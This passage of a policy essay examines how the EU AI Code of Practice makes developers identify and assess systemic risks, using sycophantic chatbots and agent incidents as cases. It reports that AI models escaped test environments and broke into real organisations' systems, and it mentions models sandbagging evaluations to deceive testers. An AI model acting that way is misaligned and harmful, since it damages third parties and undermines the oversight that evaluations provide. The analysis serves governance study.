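- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model helps to bring about;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that the model makes possible;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

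Finally, the company writes scenarios for every risk on the list.

Every signatory's list automatically includes cyber offence, one of the code's four specified risks. A risk outside the four, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions, has to qualify for inclusion. The code came out in July 2025, but suppose the developer of a popular chatbot had followed it while preparing an update like OpenAI's of that April. The developer would have had to consider public mental health, because it is one of the code's examples. The chapter's list of risk sources would have helped only a little. It names 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances, but not flattery. The closest entries are a tendency to produce misinformation, misalignment with human values, and the number of people who use the model.

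The developer might then have excluded the risk when deciding whether it was systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker chatbot can also agree with a man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him. But the risk grows with the number of users, which the chapter treats as a characteristic that contributes to systemic risk. A developer could defend either answer. The "harmful manipulation" heading probably wouldn't cover the risk, because nobody is using the model's flattery as part of a strategy.

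The chapter has only one sentence on scenarios, which calls for "appropriate" ones, including in number and level of detail. For cyber offence, a company might write "criminals use the model to attack hospitals with ransomware" or "an agent taking a hacking test gets onto the internet and breaks into a real company". The second could equally come under loss of control, and only it would have prepared a developer for the incidents of summer 2026. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three organisations because a testing partner had mistakenly given it real internet access. A company could have listed all four specified risks and still missed this scenario,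 just as having a row for "roadworks" didn't reveal the faults in Waymo's cars.

### Commitment 3: analysing each risk

For each risk it has identified, the company then takes five steps, which may overlap or repeat. Here is how they might look for the two examples:

| Step | Cyber offence | A chatbot that encourages delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information that isn't tied to one model | Review past attacks and what rival models can do | Review research and interview people who were harmed |
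| Evaluate the model | Run hacking benchmarks and have experts attempt attacks | Simulate long conversations with delusional users |
| Model the risk | Trace the steps from a criminal's request to a victim's loss | Trace the steps from a flattering answer to a crisis |
| Estimate probability and severity | Successful attacks per year and the damage they do | People harmed per year and how badly |
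| Monitor the model after release | Look for misuse in known malware and incident reports | Study user feedback, forum posts and signs of distress |

The chapter is most detailed on model evaluations. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as the attackers in the scenario would, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the company can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is about as safe as one that has already passed.

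These rules address weaknesses in testing, but what they require depends on the scenarios a company considers. For instance, a company that considers only amateur hackers has to match only amateurs' skills in its tests.

### How high the standard is

Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate, model and estimate a risk. The glossary defines the state of the art loosely, as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what the companies that provide these models accept as best. The SaferAI method is arguably at the forefront of risk modelling, but a company could object that the method's developers advise against using its exact figures for decisions.

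Commitment 2 doesn't mention the state of the art. It requires a company to follow a structured process and write appropriate scenarios, and under the glossary, best practice can be enough to make something "appropriate". A recital in the chapter's introduction says that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art. Even so, the text sets a clearer standard for analysing a known risk than for finding a new one. This seems backwards, because many failures in AI systems began with a risk that nobody had listed.

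The chapter allows the final risk estimate to be purely qualitative, such as a score of "moderate" or a pair of ratings like "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Two companies could therefore submit identical ratings for very different estimates. For example, the forecasters who disagreed by a factor of 200 about the risk of an epidemic could all have written "unlikely".

The chapter also allows numerical ranges. Even a wide range would let the AI Office see how uncertain a company was and compare the estimate with later events.

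There is a reasonable case for letting signatories estimate risk in words, because nobody knows how many people a sycophantic chatbot has harmed, and a company that had to give a figure might make one up. The AI Office also doesn't have to rely on the rating alone, because a signatory has to write a report before releasing a model. The report must justify the signatory's estimates and include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

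### Open-ended testing comes late

Signatories must also do open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. This is probably the part of the chapter most likely to reveal, before release, a hazard that nobody had listed. Yet the requirement is in Commitment 3, under which companies analyse risks they have already identified. Testers who spend a month trying to get a model to plan cyberattacks would notice only by luck that it also encourages delusions.

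The placement may not matter much to a conscientious company. The glossary says that model evaluations can serve every stage of risk assessment, and a company has to use what it knows about the model when listing risks. But neither commitment explicitly requires a company to reopen the list when a tester finds something new. The chapter calls for another round of identification if the company judges the risks unacceptable, but a hazard missing from the list can't affect that judgement.

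The rules for updates have a similar weakness. A company must complete a new assessment before releasing a change that would seriously undermine its case that a model is acceptably safe. The chapter's examples include further training that alters the model's propensities. However, the rule applies only when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case no longer holds. From the evidence it had before the April 2025 update, OpenAI could easily have concluded that nothing important had changed.

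### Identification by list

Because the Code names four risks, companies may not look for others, much like assessors who copy an old hazard list. Officials also tend to focus on the listed risks. ITPro reports that the AI Office has hired a consortium led by the consultancy Capgemini to model cyber-offence risks and build tools for evaluating them. This work will make a listed risk easier to analyse but do little to find unlisted ones.

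Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in a report from the European Commission's research centre, recommend policies that encourage standardised safety benchmarks, partly to make the identification of systemic risks more effective. A benchmark can show that a known risk applies to a new model, but only if someone has built a benchmark for that risk, and OpenAI had none for sycophancy.

Lists also have advantages. A signatory can't leave out biological weapons just because it thinks an attack is unlikely or because testing is expensive. It would be reckless to rely on each company to identify such severe harms anew. Companies also have to examine the same four subjects, so the AI Office can compare their reports and ask why one found a serious cyber risk and another didn't. If each company drew up its own list, the Office might not be able to tell whether a risk was missing because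 the model was safe or because the assessment was careless.

The list can also grow. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, within five days for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The AI Office can pass on what it learns, and other signatories then have to consider it when they make their lists, so a hazard that one company discovers could end up on every company's list. The drawback is that companies have to report only after a serious incident, although they also have to consider near misses they know about.

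On balance, the four specified risks seem a worthwhile minimum. The chapter is weaker on finding other risks, where it relies heavily on the company's imagination and goodwill.

### Systems with an intended purpose

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk by their intended use, such as education, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, whereas a general-purpose model may be risky before anyone knows what people will use it for. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a general-purpose model to a powerful jet engine that could go into many machines.

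Article 9 of the Act covers the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of high-risk systems, which is much closer to ordinary safety engineering. The developer of a credit-scoring tool can ask who will apply for loans, which groups the data represents poorly, and what happens to someone the tool wrongly rejects. Khlaaf wanted assessors to have boundaries like these.

The intended purpose matters more than foreseeability as a difference, since it determines what a team needs to foresee. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The code partly makes up for the lack of an intended purpose by requiring a signatory to explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. However, the company's customers don't have to keep to those assumptions.

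Nobody can yet compare how well the two approaches work in practice. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### What companies disclose

At least 12 AI companies had safety frameworks for their most advanced models by late 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The frameworks describe the tests and safeguards that companies intend to use as their models become more capable. So they are mainly plans for tracking known dangers, which fits Ziosi and colleagues' complaint that companies concentrate on capabilities.

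OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance and psychosis show that a company can add risks beyond the four. But OpenAI made those tests standard six months after the sycophantic update, so they are better evidence that it learned from an incident than that it can find new hazards in advance.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether this has improved. Signatories have to describe their identification process to the AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary of their reports, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

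In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that even the AI Office sees too little of how companies make these choices. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, she writes, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This slightly overstates the problem for signatories, who have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But the public has no right to see those decisions, and the Office has to know what to ask for.

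The AI Office and the signatories also meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that one meeting covered how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation and whether to combine companies' forecasts of future capabilities. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the taskforce discussed using real-world usage data in risk assessments. Such data could help with hazards such as emotional dependence, which appeared in forum posts before companies tested for it.

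At the same meeting, the AI Office addressed clauses that let companies rely on marginal risk. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. That should make it harder for a series of small increases in risk to pass unnoticed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

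The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq mentions no questions about how companies look for unlisted risks, but Mätzler says that developers of systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess systemic risks.

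After the escapes from test environments, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. The Commission received their replies on 24 November, KultureGeek reports.

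Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies. It has not imposed a penalty yet, but a fine could reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Whether the Act applies to internal research is disputed. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging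 Face.

On that reading, a company would first come under the Act when its precautions failed, which is too late for risk identification to help. The code starts earlier, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout development. But they don't have to complete a full assessment, with a list of risks and scenarios, until just before they put a model on the market. Until then they can rely on lighter evaluations at points they choose, and an agent may escape during a lighter evaluation of its hacking skills.
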